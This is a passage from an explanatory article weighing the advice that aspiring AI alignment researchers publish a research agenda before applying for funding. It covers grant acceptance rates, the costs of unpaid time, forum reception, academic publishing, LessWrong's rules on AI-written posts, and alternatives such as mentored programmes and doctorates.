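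These three stories also can't show how often the approach works. They are easy to find because all three researchers became well known. The stories would be the same whether three out of ten people who published this way found funding, a 30% success rate, or three out of three hundred, a 1% rate. People who published for a year, got nowhere and returned to their old jobs have little reason to write about it, and the LTFF's reports leave them out. Even Byrnes probably described his rejection only because things worked out afterwards.

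Someone who writes about alignment every evening for a year is likely to be unusually persistent and interested in the subject, and those qualities might win a grant without the posts. A higher acceptance rate among people who publish would therefore not prove that publishing caused it.

The LTFF accepted 54% of the applications it considered in the second half of 2021, excluding those it rejected without a full review. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the equivalent rate was 50%, or 37.4% with immediate rejections included, according to Bergal and colleagues. These rates give a rough idea of the odds at the time, but they can't be used to test the advice to publish first because they don't separate applicants who had published from those who hadn't, or independent researchers from students and organisations.

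LTFF grants were becoming harder to get. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund also raised its standard at the end of 2022, when less money was available, and estimated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. By then, Wentworth and Kosoy had already received their first LTFF grants, and Byrnes had found his other funder.

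In late 2021, Wentworth and Hubinger discussed how they would judge grant applications. They expected to rank the applications very differently but to agree on most of the ones that deserved funding, because there was enough money for any project with a plausible case.

A funder could test the advice much better by recording which applicants, including rejected ones, had published first. It could then compare applicants who had published with those who hadn't, matching proposals that received the same rating from reviewers who hadn't seen the posts.

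## What does publishing first cost, and when does it fail?

Without such a test, applicants have to weigh an uncertain benefit against drawbacks that are easier to see. For most people, the largest drawback is the unpaid time they spend working out an agenda and writing it up.

### Unpaid time

In the comments under Wentworth's 2021 post, a reader proposed spending about eight weeks trying to solve alignment, then writing up the results and applying for a grant. The reader asked how long the attempt should last to bring the risk of a mistaken rejection below 10%. The reply was that eight weeks is short for doing anything at all, because newcomers need time to get going and to make their background assumptions clear. Twelve to 16 weeks was "probably more appropriate", though this was a guess that ended in a question mark.

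Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 that year. At that rate,

$90,000 ÷ 52 ≈ $1,730 a week,

so 12 weeks without pay cost about $21,000 and 16 weeks about $28,000, before tax. People with well-paid jobs in industry give up more. In 2023 a guest fund manager at the LTFF said that the fund often gave people about six months to try out alignment research, usually at 70% of what they could earn in industry. Someone who could earn $120,000 would have received $42,000 for those six months. If they had first spent 12 to 16 weeks preparing without pay, they would already have lost $28,000 to $37,000, and the grant paid only for further work.

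But the manager made that remark to encourage a software engineer with no alignment results to apply. When a funder is willing to pay for the trial, the applicant may not need to do an unpaid one.

Byrnes avoided losing income by keeping his job until he had a grant. At eight hours a week, 12 to 16 weeks of full-time work (480 to 640 hours) takes 60 to 80 weeks. Byrnes spent roughly that long, about 15 months, on alignment before looking for money. He called this extremely low-risk, but he also found such intense hobbies exhausting alongside a job and children, and he warned that some jobs leave no time or energy for them. The software engineer had a comfortable remote job and was still too tired after work to write with the care that alignment needs.

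### Posts that get no reply

A writer may spend time on a post and get no response. Wentworth says that many experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, partly because explaining a disagreement is a lot of work and partly because there are too many posts to read. By one user's count, LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026, or about 18 a day.

Another commenter under Wentworth's post, an independent researcher, thought it about equally valid to describe the forums as a big tent that welcomes every new idea or as a social media hang-out for researchers who like particular problems and styles of work. The commenter warned newcomers that good new ideas may not attract much interest there, and advised them not to tie their self-worth to the response.

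Getting no comments also weakens a later application. The favourable comments under Wentworth's early posts served partly as a reference, but a fund manager who opens a post without comments has only the post itself to judge. The author also learns little, because they can't tell whether the idea is bad, the explanation is unclear or the right people never saw it.

Wentworth's solution is to message particular researchers for feedback, which he says makes them much more likely to share their opinion. This is probably the best solution, though it works just as well for an unpublished draft.

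### Posts or papers?

Some topics get a better reception on the forums than others. Koen Holtman, a self-funded safety researcher with a long career in industry and academia, described "somewhat of a filter bubble effect". He said people excited about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, post more, so the topic looks more popular among safety researchers than it is. He prefers to build systems with the desired safety properties from the start. Someone with an agenda like his may find fewer readers on the forums than the number of people working on the subject would suggest.

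Academic reviewers may give a post no weight. Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who wrote on LessWrong that some of the site's claims make established researchers think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most certain. Researchers in natural language processing have also complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they ignore the main academic venues.

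One reader of Wentworth's post argued for academia. If alignment is preparadigmatic, the reader wrote, researchers should try to make it an ordinary academic field by solving concrete problems, and they risk spending too long on agendas. The reader knew of well-known researchers in another field who avoided AI safety because they found progress hard to measure. The reader also argued that working alone slows people down, and suggested finding a good supervisor, even one who works on something else but is happy for the student to pursue safety.

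Transformer argued more broadly in 2025 that by building its own publishing system, the AI safety community escaped slow journals but gave up outside scrutiny and some of the public trust that academic science enjoys. The usual reply is that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews, a practice that a major conference has condemned.

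Both sides are mostly arguing about results, though. Machine learning conferences don't usually publish a plan or a new way of looking at a problem without an experiment or proof to support it. Someone with only an agenda therefore has no paper to submit, and loses nothing academically by posting it. Once they have a small result, they can put it in a preprint (a paper released before peer review) and post a summary on LessWrong. That takes longer, but it gives academic reviewers something they recognise.

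### Priority and dangerous ideas

Posting an agenda also gives away ideas before the author can use them. Machine learning researchers release preprints partly to reduce the risk that somebody else will publish first. A dated post likewise proves that its author had an idea by a certain day, but academics may not accept this as a claim to credit. One academic said in a LessWrong discussion that machine learning researchers would regard publishing a framing without a strong result and expecting citations as "flag planting". Forum users tend to overestimate how original they are, because other people may have had the same idea and not bothered to share it.

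Another researcher replied that a good framing can make later experiments possible. One example was the distinction between outer alignment (giving an AI system the right objective) and inner alignment (making sure the system adopts it). The academic had already suggested a middle ground and thought it was good to reward people for sharing such ideas.

Theft of ideas is probably a small risk for someone seeking a first grant. Few people read most posts closely enough to steal from them, and an applicant who believes the problem is important should be fairly pleased if someone else starts work on it.

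The danger that an agenda might help people build powerful AI sooner is harder to dismiss. The software engineer who was too tired to write after work described this problem in May 2023. Funders want evidence of ability that they can easily assess, and applicants usually provide it by publishing. But the engineer wanted to work on ideas like Wentworth's theory of abstraction, and feared that anything good they found might also make AI more capable.

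The engineer got conflicting advice. One commenter mostly advised avoiding research that would do harm if others learned of it. The engineer objected that interpretability might be both dangerous and essential. Another commenter argued that unpublished research quickly loses its value, so anything that could help alignment should be published while it is still useful. A third suggested doing the work but keeping it from the wrong people.

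An agenda is usually safer to publish than a finished method, because it describes a problem that the author hasn't solved yet. Applicants who are still worried can publish the problem, why they chose it and how they would judge success, and send the technical details to the funder privately. Leaving out the details makes the public version less convincing, since they are often the best evidence of skill.

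### AI-written posts

LessWrong's moderators have to pick out newcomers' agendas from many AI-generated posts. One moderator described getting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. The team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them, or about 25 to 75 seconds per post.

LessWrong used to let established users write with AI if they avoided the typical style of an AI assistant and spent at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word agenda. In early 2026 the site admitted that this had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else. Established users must now put AI output in a labelled block that names the model. The table lists the main distinctions, including some that moderators explained in the comments.

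| The author's own writing | AI output |
|---|---|
| Text that a person wrote and an AI model edited lightly | Text that a person wrote and an AI model substantially rewrote |
| A person's own account of facts or arguments they found with AI help | Text that an AI model wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards |
| Dictated text that an AI model transcribed and lightly tidied | Whole phrases copied from a conversation with an AI model |

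LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled AI text. The test now applies to established users as well as newcomers, and the team planned to make it stricter. First-time writers can't include any AI-written text, even in labelled blocks.

The moderators' main reason is that readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks why the author is so confident about a claim, the answer shouldn't be that an AI model wrote the sentence and the author isn't confident. A fund manager who reads an agenda to find out what an applicant understands has the same concern.

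Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his own widely read posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has an AI model turn it into prose in his style, then edits the result. The moderators told him those posts were fine, and one reported that they all scored zero on the test. But a moderator said that even experienced users often misjudge whether they can stand behind AI-edited text as their own, and offered to check such posts before publication.

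Another user argued that the rules discourage people from using AI to do alignment research, since good work would be grouped with junk. A moderator replied that AI models at the time couldn't do such research without an expert. That answer gets weaker as the models improve. Applicants whose research depends heavily on AI should expect to explain, in their own words, what they did and how they checked it.

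Length can still be a problem for newcomers, even if they wrote every word themselves. In one of its standard rejection notices, LessWrong asks authors to try again with something short that focuses on their strongest argument, "rather than a long, comprehensive essay", which is what a research agenda becomes if it follows all of Wentworth's instructions. Newcomers would probably do better to start with a short post about one problem, and publish the full agenda once the moderators and some readers know them. Rejected posts are also public, usually with the reason for each decision, so that anyone can check whether the moderators missed something good, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*.

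Getting past the moderators doesn't guarantee readers. One EA Forum user wanted to give new authors a chance, but found that most of the long, complicated posts by new users were entirely AI-generated. Just reading the titles made this person want to leave. Academic sites have the same problem. Cohen (2026), the director of SocArXiv, a social science preprint site, explained that it had turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease pressure on its moderators.

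A polished agenda is therefore weaker evidence than it was when Wentworth gave his advice. A LessWrong user called writing something yourself "a proof-of-work" that AI greatly reduces. Answering objections in the comments still helps, though applicants can use AI for that too. A live conversation, like the one Hubinger had with Carauleanu before recommending his grant, is harder to fake.

### Private drafts and mentored programmes

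Applicants can avoid several of these problems by sending a draft privately to a few researchers. No moderator has to approve it, and the author decides who sees the risky parts. This suits people who already know someone in the field or whose ideas might be dangerous. A reader who likes the draft may also agree to act as a reference. But funders can't come across a private draft by themselves, and feedback from a few readers may not be enough. According to *Independent research*, McCaslin already had feedback from some senior researchers when Eth urged her to post more unfinished work.

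A mentored programme such as MATS suits people who can't yet say what the most important problems are or how they would work on them. A mentor who knows the field regularly criticises their work and can later vouch for them. They give up some independence, because the mentor may influence their choice of problem. Places are also hard to get. Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

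People who want to do experiments can build a public record more easily by contributing to open-source projects such as TransformerLens, a tool for studying the insides of language models. One independent researcher recommended this after leaving a job and spending six months learning the necessary skills. The code is public and gives a funder some evidence of technical ability, though not of the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

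A doctorate suits people who need a steady income and whose work can produce papers along the way. Supporters point out that a student with a relaxed supervisor gets three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. Critics reply that the pressure to publish pushes students towards safe topics. One critic knew roughly a dozen of the professors on a list of academics interested in AI safety, and guessed that only one or two of those would happily support truly exploratory work. But a software engineer with a spouse and two children wrote that living on 6- to 12-month grants was far too insecure, and a well-received agenda wouldn't have changed that.
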